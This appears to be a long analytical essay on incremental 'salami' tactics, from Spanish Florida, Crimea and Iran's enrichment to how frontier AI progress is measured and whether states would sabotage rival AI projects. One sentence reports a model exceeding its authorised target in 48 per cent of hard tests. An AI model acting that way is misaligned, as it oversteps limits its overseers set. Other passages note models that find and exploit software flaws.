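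War with Britain gave the United States its next chance to take Spanish territory. Southern politicians wanted to seize all of Florida. The Senate narrowly refused, but Congress authorised the capture of Mobile, where the Spanish garrison surrendered without a fight in April 1813.

In 1817 adventurers led by a Scot, Gregor MacGregor, took Amelia Island in Spanish Florida and proclaimed a republic. After they left, a French privateer occupied it in the name of independent Mexico. President Monroe sent troops to clear the island that December and used the disorder to argue that Spain no longer governed Florida.

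General Jackson crossed the border three months later with more than 1,000 men and orders to fight the Seminoles. He also took the Spanish forts at St Marks and Pensacola, whose garrisons gave up without a fight. Monroe stopped him before he reached St Augustine and rebuked him strongly enough to persuade the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, that Jackson had acted on his own. Adams was telling Onís that if they didn't reach an agreement soon, Spain would have no Florida left to give. In 1819 Spain ceded the territory, and the United States agreed to pay up to $5 million of private claims against Spain.

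The disavowals made each step harder to attribute to the American government, which is the problem with a red line that can't be verified. But they don't seem to have decided the outcome. Spanish leaders thought the American conduct Machiavellian, but they gave way because they had no army to spare and no allies. At a conference in 1818, the European powers agreed to refuse Spain military help whatever terms it offered. With stronger forces in Florida, Spain might have stopped the seizures at Baton Rouge without knowing who had planned the one there.

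### Soldiers without insignia

Russia used similar methods in Georgia and Ukraine, which *Salami Tactics* presents as the modern counterpart to Florida. For years Russia had given passports to people in the Georgian region of South Ossetia, which later let President Putin say he was protecting Russian citizens. In August 2008, separatist attacks provoked Georgia's president into assaulting the region, and Russian troops occupied South Ossetia and Abkhazia in a five-day war. The United States flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but did not retaliate further. Afterwards, the occupying forces periodically moved border fences forward at night.

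In February 2014, soldiers in unmarked uniforms set up checkpoints across the land route to Crimea and seized its parliament, airports and military bases. Putin suggested they were local self-defence groups who might have bought their uniforms in shops, and admitted only later that Russian servicemen had been involved. The new Ukrainian government told its forces not to resist. It had no American military support and feared that sending reinforcements would give Russia an excuse for a larger invasion.

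Putin may not have planned this far ahead. The fall of Ukraine's pro-Russian president that month appears to have surprised him, and he would probably have preferred keeping an ally in Kyiv to annexing part of the country. But the seizure of Crimea made further steps possible, and Russian-backed forces soon took over government buildings in the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk. In 2022 Russia gave up small steps and tried to defeat Ukraine outright, so this series also ended in a major war, although the taker started it.

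### Steps that leave no record

All these counts include only states that decided to act, so they leave out any government that considered seizing an island and decided against it, possibly because deterrence worked.

This can make small seizures look more promising than they are. If 100 governments are each tempted by a piece of a neighbour's land, fear of the response might stop 80 of them while the other 20 go ahead. If 12 of those seizures last, a historian who counts attempts will find that 60 per cent succeeded, but only 12 per cent of the tempted governments gained anything. The 20 that acted probably also faced the weakest opponents, so a government that copied them against a stronger opponent should not expect the same success rate.

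Altman found that, since 1945, states have turned towards seizing thinly populated places without garrisons. This is indirect evidence of the missing cases, because it suggests that the risk of war deters states from seizing more valuable places.

Other omissions make small steps look rarer and less successful than they are. Lists of conquests may leave out a fence moved a few metres at night or a patrol that goes slightly further each month. Altman's finding that states seldom take territory slice by slice therefore applies only to slices large enough for historians to notice.

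## What does Iran's nuclear programme show about creeping toward a technical threshold?

Iran's nuclear programme is the closest historical case of a state advancing a technology in small steps under a rival's threat of attack. There is also a very detailed record of Iran's progress towards being able to build a nuclear weapon. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, measured Iran's enriched uranium for most of two decades and reported the results every three months. For much of that time, Israel was threatening to bomb the enrichment plants.

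### Enrichment and breakout time

Only one kind of uranium atom, uranium-235, can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and it makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share by removing other atoms. Iran enriches uranium with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas fast enough to separate the heavier atoms from the lighter ones.

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and removes only atoms that aren't uranium-235.

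| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Atoms left | Atoms removed since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | natural uranium | 1,000 | – |
| 4% | power reactors | 175 | 825 |
| 20% | some research reactors | 35 | 140 |
| 60% | almost no civilian use | 12 | 23 |
| 90% | weapons | 8 | 4 |

Real plants also lose some uranium-235, and engineers measure the work in a more complicated way, but the pattern is similar. The Belfer Center (2013) estimated that enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes roughly 90 per cent of the work needed for a weapon. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much work remains. Going from 60 to 90 per cent takes much less effort than going from 4 to 20, even though it sounds like a larger step.

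Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, starting with the uranium and centrifuges it already has. It doesn't include building the bomb, which could take months or more than a year. Before Iran's 2015 agreement with the major powers, American officials put its breakout time at two or three months. They put it at about a year while the agreement held, and at one or two weeks by 2024.

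### The red line of 2012

Iran announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium to about 3.5 per cent. The IAEA's board had already reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which ordered it to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it didn't. In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes.

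In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon bomb at the UN and drew a red line across it. He divided uranium enrichment into low, medium and high stages and said that the world must stop Iran before it completed the medium stage (Netanyahu 2012, *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*). He expected Iran to complete that stage by the following summer, after which it would be a few months or even weeks from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

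He also said he had put the line on enrichment because it took thousands of centrifuges in large plants that Israel could see and bomb. Iran could make a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, which foreign spies might never find. So he drew the line some way short of the weapon, at the last stage where he trusted a rival of Iran to notice and intervene.

Netanyahu gave no figure in kilograms. Analysts estimated one by working out how much uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent would be enough for one bomb after further enrichment. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, used 240 to 250 kg. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) thought the amount might be about 200 kg, depending on how Iran arranged its centrifuges.

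Iran stayed below all of these figures. By May 2013 it had made 324 kg of the gas but had converted 142 kg to oxide for reactor fuel, leaving 182 kg, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran*. Three months later, the group reported in *The August IAEA Report on Iran* that the stock was 185.8 kg. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear expert at Carnegie, said Iran did not want to provoke an Israeli attack, Ynetnews reported.

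By early 2013, Iran had produced more than enough enriched uranium for one bomb, but its stockpile held less than that amount. The Jerusalem Center's *Understanding the Current State of the Iranian Nuclear Challenge* (2013) put one bomb's worth at 225 kg and Iran's production so far at 280 kg, but noted that Iran had removed 112.6 kg of this from its stockpile. The removed material still mattered because Iran could turn it from oxide back into gas, although this would have taken time and inspectors would probably have noticed.

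The speech's effect is hard to judge. Iran had been converting some of its gas before Netanyahu spoke, and it had a reactor to fuel. In the summer of 2013 it also got a new president who wanted relief from sanctions. But fuel needs alone are unlikely to have kept the stock just under one bomb's worth for most of a year, so the threat probably had some effect.

The line also left other routes open, one of the weaknesses that Altman identified in red lines. Iran kept making low-enriched uranium and installing centrifuges, both of which shorten breakout time even if the stock of gas enriched to 20 per cent does not grow. Netanyahu complained in a later speech, summarised by the United Nations, that Iran was getting ready to race across the line.

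### An agreement and its collapse

Iran gave up its gas enriched to 20 per cent as part of a bargain. Under an interim agreement in November 2013, it turned half of the stock into reactor fuel and diluted the rest, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. The full agreement of July 2015 lifted many sanctions. In return, Iran accepted limits of 3.67 per cent enrichment, 300 kg of low-enriched gas and about 5,000 working centrifuges at its main plant, Natanz, for ten to fifteen years. It put thousands of other centrifuges into storage, so it could later undo much of what it had conceded.

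President Trump took the United States out of the agreement on 8 May 2018. Exactly a year later Iran began dropping its commitments one at a time, and by February 2021 it had dropped them all, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

These steps were small and repeated, but Iran wanted other governments to respond to them, whereas a state using typical salami tactics, such as taking an islet, hopes its rival will let the matter drop. Iran was hoping for money, and it gave European governments 60-day deadlines to make up for the American sanctions. It also announced most of the early steps in advance and said that it could reverse what it had done.

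Two of the largest steps also came after attacks on the programme. Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021, weeks after the assassination of its leading nuclear scientist, and began enriching to 60 per cent that April, days after an explosion at Natanz. It blamed Israel for both attacks. Pressure short of war may have hastened the steps it was meant to prevent.

During 2022 Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium passed about 42 kg, which the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb if enriched further. That put Iran well past the point Netanyahu had warned about ten years earlier, but Israel did not bomb its plants. Netanyahu was out of office for almost all of that year, and after returning in December he waited another two and a half years before bombing them.

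In December 2024, Iran changed what it fed into the centrifuges producing 60 per cent enriched uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, from uranium enriched to 5 per cent to uranium enriched to 20 per cent. This raised the plant's output to more than 34 kg a month, or roughly enough for one bomb every five or six weeks. The change would not have broken a limit on enrichment levels, because the product was no purer than before.

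| Date in 2025 | Stock of 60% uranium |
|---|---|
| 8 February | 274.8 kg |
| 17 May | 408.6 kg |
| 13 June | 440.9 kg |

The Associated Press (2025) reported that the last of these amounts could have made as many as ten bombs. Iran's enriched uranium of all grades totalled 9,874.9 kg, nearly fifty times the 2015 agreement's limit.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the time the attacks ended on 24 June, the two countries had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that inspectors had been inside.

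### Stopping short of a bomb

Nobody has shown that Iran decided to build a nuclear weapon. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that it was not building one, and that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Political scientists call this nuclear hedging, which means keeping the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly while deliberately not building one.

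Iran has taken every step toward a bomb except the one that its rivals have promised to fight over. This hedging lets it remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and avoid the reaction that a nuclear test would bring. Its stock of uranium gives it something to trade, and it can still build a bomb if its situation gets worse.

But hedging becomes more dangerous as breakout time shrinks. While Iran was a year away, its rivals could expect inspectors to notice an attempt to build a bomb with months to spare. Once breakout time fell to one or two weeks, they might have learned of it too late. Iran's leaders may have had the same intentions throughout, and may have thought they were showing restraint by stopping enrichment at 60 per cent. Other governments still had less and less time to find out if they had misjudged those intentions.

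Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explained in *Known Unknowns* (2014) how uncertainty of this kind can cause a preventive war. In their model, one state decides whether to invest in weapons that will later make it much stronger, and its rival decides whether to attack first. If the rival can see the investment, its threat to attack deters the state from investing, and there is no war. If the state can invest in secret, it may be tempted to finish the weapons and present them as a fait accompli. The rival knows this, so it may attack without proof, and it will sometimes attack a state that wasn't arming. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

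An invented example, simpler than their model, shows how much the decision to attack depends on detection. Suppose a rival would lose 20 units if the other state got a bomb, and 5 by attacking, which would reliably prevent it. The rival thinks there is an even chance that the other state is secretly trying to build one, and if it waits, it will attack only if it detects an attempt. If it would miss a tenth of attempts, its expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5) = 3.25 units, which is less than 5, so it waits. If it would miss four-fifths of them, its expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5) = 8.5 units, so it attacks, even though it thinks an attempt is no more likely than before.

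The theory fits the attack of June 2025 only partly. There was little doubt about the uranium, since inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg. But they had not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so they could not say how many centrifuges it had. Fordow was using only about 350 centrifuges for its final stage of enrichment, which suggests a secret plant fed with 60 per cent uranium could be quite small. Israel also said it had evidence of work on a weapon, the kind of activity Netanyahu had said in 2012 might escape detection.

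### After the strikes

The bombing made Iran's programme much harder to measure. Estimates of the delay it caused ranged from a few months, in a leaked American intelligence assessment, to about two years, according to American officials. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister told the IAEA that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, and it may have moved some of them. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites.

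Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in September 2025, but Iran cancelled them on 20 November, the day the agency's board adopted another resolution on its programme. In February 2026 the agency saw regular traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. It asked to look inside, but Iran did not let it in. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, two days after a round of talks in Geneva. By June the agency could provide no information on the stock's size, composition or whereabouts, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

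An initial deal to end that war requires Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). By late November, talks over the uranium had stalled and mediators were warning that fighting could resume (Webindia123, *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026). The IAEA's board had voted 23 to 3 in September to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association considered action there unlikely because Russia and China opposed the decision and both have a veto (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

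Nearly a year and a half after Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refuses to discuss resuming inspections as long as the United States threatens further attacks. Iran's rivals are unlikely to drop the threat while they can't see what Iran is doing. Debs and Monteiro's argument fits this stand-off better than it fits the first attack.

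### Did the small steps work?

Iran's nuclear programme can be read as a success for small steps, at least until 2025. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, both before they started operating. Iran announced its first low-enriched uranium in 2006, and no state bombed its enrichment plants for the next 19 years. By then Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges and enough uranium for several bombs, far more than Israel would have accepted in a single step.

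But the small size of the steps doesn't fully explain those 19 years. For several of them, Iran had scaled back its programme, first under the interim agreement and then under the full one. It also had missiles and the support of Hezbollah, a powerful Lebanese militia on Israel's border, so an attack would have risked serious retaliation whatever Iran was doing with its centrifuges. Iran also faced heavy sanctions, sabotage and the killing of its scientists in response to its steps, and it still had no bomb at the end.

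The other reading is that the steps added up until Israel would no longer tolerate them. The timing gives this some support, because Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew by about three-fifths in the four months before the attack. But the stock had passed the amount needed for one bomb in 2022, and Israel didn't attack then, so the size of the stock can't be the whole explanation. Attacking had also become less dangerous for Israel, which in the autumn of 2024 crippled Hezbollah and destroyed much of Iran's air defence. In Maass's model, a rival is more likely to retaliate if it grows more afraid of further losses or expects retaliation to do it less harm, and both were true of Israel.

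This one case can't show whether Iran's nuclear steps or Israel's victories led to the attack, because Fordow's output jumped within weeks of those victories. The most plausible account is that Iran's steps gave Israel a growing motive to attack, and the events of 2024 gave it the opportunity. If so, taking small steps delayed the attack for a long time but did not make Iran safe, because the steps Israel had tolerated still gave it reason to attack once attacking became easier. As late as May 2025, Iran seemed to have got away with creeping to the edge of a bomb, but a month later its main plants were in ruins.

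Governments could argue about Iran's programme in detail because they could measure enrichment in percentages and uranium in kilograms, had inspectors to check both, and knew fairly well how much uranium a bomb needs. Like Iran's nuclear programme, an AI programme advances by degrees, has civilian uses that give each step an innocent explanation, and depends on large installations that outsiders can see. But it has no agreed measure of danger, no known threshold at which the danger begins, and no international inspectors. Its developers can also copy a finished model, which is impossible with 440 kg of uranium.

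## What is a small step in frontier AI, and how small are the steps?

Inspectors could describe each of Iran's nuclear steps by the enrichment percentage and weight of its uranium. Steps in AI take more varied forms, and the company taking one usually chooses its size, timing and name. Researchers outside the companies still measure progress, and their figures show roughly how far apart successive models are.

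### Seven kinds of step

The most familiar step is a larger training run. Developers begin a new model with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. With more computing power, more data or better methods, it predicts more accurately, which tends to improve its other abilities.

A developer can also train an existing model further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general ability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. At the index's recent rate of increase, a 22-point gain takes about a year and a half.

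The public mostly sees numbered releases, and the numbers are a poor guide to how large each step is. In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a new generation number and a price two and a half times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but two outside groups disagreed about whether the new generation was much of a step. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 on its main index, though Astra did slightly better at coding and used far less text to do it (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI put Astra four points ahead of Sol on a different index, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

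Companies also use their models before they sell them, and a model can spread from one team to the whole company without any announcement. Anthropic treated company-wide use as a serious step with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it finished in early 2026. It held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use an early version widely, because it worried the model might damage internal systems.

Other steps need no new model. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. A company can give an agent more time, wider access to its files or less supervision. The financial company Ramp left Claude Fable 5.1 running for 38 hours, during which it corrected mislabelled data and ran six sets of experiments, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *GPT-6来了，立摘ASI坐标系今日金牌* (2026). How much risk this freedom adds depends on the model. When OpenAI gave its models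 very hard or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

A developer can also have AI do more of its research work, such as writing code and running experiments. This could speed up every later step.

Finally, a developer can relax a safeguard. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, will look for security holes in source code for any user, which Anthropic's earlier safeguards did not allow. It still refuses to search compiled programs, where that help is more useful to attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that the change helps defenders, and it probably does.

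### Who decides how large a step is

A developer saves many versions of a model during training and picks one to release. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay noticed pairs of entries with the same date on a chart of Anthropic's models and inferred that each pair was two versions of one model. The scores within each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's recent pace.

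Anthropic also offers the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Approving another customer for Mythos is a step too, even though it involves no new training.

A developer's judgement of a step's size can affect how closely it looks for danger. Anthropic must publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last full risk report, and Anthropic decides which models qualify. For some models that don't advance the frontier, it may skip its most laborious tests, such as trials measuring how much a model helps people do dangerous work. Skipping these tests is reasonable for any one model, but it would be risky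 if each model only had to resemble the one before, because small increases could add up. It therefore matters that Anthropic compares new models with those in its last full report.

Suppose a company improves its best model by six points in five months. It could release the whole gain at once or in three updates of two points each. If it chose the smaller updates, outsiders could not tell from the releases alone whether the company was using small steps as a tactic or drifting into them without a plan.

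### Fourteen points a year

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than three dozen tests into one score for general ability. Epoch AI needs a combined score because the best models soon get nearly everything right on any single test, which then can't show further progress. It uses at least four test results for each model. It estimates how hard each test is and how able each model is at the same time, so it can compare models that took different tests.

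Before September 2024 the best score was rising by about 6 points a year. That month OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year in close to a straight line. Epoch AI lists every model that set a record along the way. These are the most recent in its September 2026 data:

| Release | Model | Score | Gain on last record | 90% interval |
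|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 2.49 | – |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 0.29 | 149–152 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 2.77 | 151–155 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 2.01 | 153–157 |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 1.15 | 154–160 |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 2.33 | 156–161 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 3.16 | 159–165 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 159–166 |

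Between September 2024 and June 2026, developers set a new record every seven or eight weeks on average, typically by about two points. Only two of the twelve gains exceeded three points, and the largest was 6.0 points, for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

Most of these steps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's scores for a given model also change. In its September data, Epoch scored o3 at 147, not the 149 that Lorica gives, and it raised Astra from 166 to 169 within about two months. An outsider often can't be sure that a new record-holder is better than the last one, even when the trend over a year is obvious.

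On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous record was 169, held by Astra, which had been released just over nine weeks earlier. A five-point gain usually takes about four months. Epoch's trend line predicted 168 for that week, with a 90 per cent range of 164.5 to 174.1, so the score was unusually high but just inside the range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the jump notable but cautioned that it was only one data point.

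### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time people needed to do the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR put this at 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 (AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein). The model itself may take much less time.

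METR's chart at first showed the horizon doubling about every seven months, but by September 2026 newer data suggested that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months, as 新智元 reported. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found some abilities still growing exponentially. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year, taking Opus 4.5's horizon to about 39 hours by November 2026. But at that rate, a model released two months after the last record would be only about 40 per cent ahead of it.

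The update also added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did worse on these. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

### A sharp turn in pretraining loss

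Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece of text that came next, its loss on that piece is −log *p*, and the developer averages this over the sample. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5, and its chief scientist proposed that developers use the measure to set shared safety standards (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

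METR fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the right answer rose by about 2 per cent a year before February 2026 and 17 per cent a year after it.

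The break may simply reflect a backlog of research. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving together. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, argues that this backlog should be the default explanation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He also reports a worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it. The backlog explanation is plausible, but it would still mean that two years of postponed progress arrived within months.

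Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). This helps explain how the ECI could climb steadily through 2025 while OpenAI's pretraining stood still. It is less clear why the ECI's trend didn't change when the trend in loss did. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so better prediction may not improve final results in proportion.

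### Steady progress or jumps?

The ECI is the best evidence for gradual progress. The highest score on it rose at a nearly constant rate for almost two years, while the lead passed between companies and they tried different methods. Companies release models so often that each new one arrives soon before or after others. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released one model each on three consecutive days. High scores have not yet led to AI suddenly taking over skilled work. Epoch tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from its own staff's jobs, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

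But developers have sometimes found a new model so much more capable that they changed their plans. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in cybersecurity skill. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them by itself, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after finding similar skills in the model that became Astra. A company that changes its plans this way gives up revenue or time, so its surprise is more believable than a claim in an advertisement. Anthropic still judged that the overall risk of catastrophe remained low with Mythos Preview.

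The pace may also be increasing. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier rate. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the study, points out that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

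*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous blogger, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. If so, its progress won't necessarily keep accelerating. Either way, the industry's record looked smooth partly because one company sped up as the other was losing its lead.

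### Models the public hasn't seen

The ECI's record covers models that outsiders can test, but developers also have models that outsiders can't. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2. METR plotted that internal model but left it out of its fitted lines.

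Such a gap can make several modest gains inside a company look like one jump to everyone else. At 14 points a year, a developer that kept its best models private for six months would be about seven points ahead of what the public could see, which is more than any single gain in Epoch's list. If it then released its latest model, a rival government would see the whole advance at once.

Even invited outsiders can't always report what they find. Anthropic let METR examine evidence about unreleased models, then redacted most of what METR considered most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check them the way they could check a published count of centrifuges.

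### How a smooth index can hide a sudden change

A single mistake can make some tasks fail. To break into a well-defended network, for example, an attacker may need to get hundreds of actions right. Suppose a task takes 500 actions, any error ends the attempt, and the errors are independent. The chance of finishing is the chance of getting one action right, raised to the 500th power.

| Errors per 1,000 actions | Chance of completing the task |
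|---|---|
| 20 | 0.004% |
| 10 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 1 | 61% |

A test that scored individual actions would show a rise from 98 to 99.9 per cent, which looks minor. But anyone who gave the model the whole task would see it go from never succeeding to usually succeeding. Real agents can often notice and fix their mistakes, which makes the change less abrupt, but learning to do that could itself cause a jump in the success rate.

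A combined score can also hide a gain in one area if progress elsewhere is slower. Epoch gave Astra 166 overall, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 was still ahead with 167. A model's abilities in cybersecurity or pathogen design could likewise be well above its average, and a government would care more about those abilities than about the overall score.

Whether a release looks like a jump also depends on which model it is compared with. Claude Fable 5 raised the ECI record by less than a point in June 2026, yet the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it a step change, especially in long sessions on hard problems (*Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Fable 5 scored nearly five points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier, so Anthropic's customers got about four months of progress in that time.

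Another change occurs when a skill becomes cheap and widely available. Epoch researchers used GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, to attack six recent versions of Firefox by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. It built a working attack on each for about $1,000. Such attacks had previously required considerable time and expertise, or special access to a leading model. A developer can't recall a downloadable model once people have copies, and the model's release would not show up in a record of the best score.

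Mowshowitz quotes the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss. Without knowing which skills appear at which score, evaluators can't rely on a smooth index for warning. They have to test for dangerous skills directly, which means thinking of them in advance.

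## Would a rival state respond to the next step toward superintelligence?

A government watching a rival's AI industry sees a new record every couple of months, usually by a small margin. It could try to slow the rival down at any of these steps, but it would need a reason to act at that step and not the one before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known argument that a state would eventually act, and that the leading state will hold back because it expects this. The argument is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

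### How MAIM would work

The three authors argue that waiting is dangerous for a country that is behind. If its rival builds a superintelligence, the rival may be able to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of the system and put everyone in danger. The authors therefore expect states to disable a threatening AI project before it is finished.

In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang don't expect states to attack ordinary AI research. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of AI research and each generation designs the next. AI-assisted research, which people still direct, doesn't count as one.

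A recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. If AI ability, on some scale, doubles every year, a country six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If a recursion cut the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead would make its systems 64 times as capable.

The response would come in stages. A state might first secretly sabotage a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. As MIRI explains, escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

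Under MAIM, each state is supposed to hold back because it expects to spend billions on a project that its rivals will wreck before completion. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, because the attempt will probably fail. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens harm that would outweigh the gains from a successful attempt. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment after an attack, whereas states under MAIM would strike first. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at his centre, compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They think AI projects are easy targets for now because data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, the supply of advanced chips is fragile, and most laboratories have poor security.

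### The objection from small steps

Deterrence of this kind needs a red line, and MIRI's essay lists seven conditions it must meet. The first three concern the line, the next two the threat, and the last two the state it is meant to deter.

| Condition | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|
| The rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the line | A recursion leaves very little distance between permitted use and decisive advantage |
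| The defender can monitor the line | Even developers struggle to predict what a new model can do |
| The defender can state the line clearly | AI's contribution to research grows smoothly |
| The defender is able to carry out its threat | Sabotage probably delays a project without stopping it |
| The defender is willing to carry it out | Open attacks could lead to war |
| The threatened harm exceeds the gain | A delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance |
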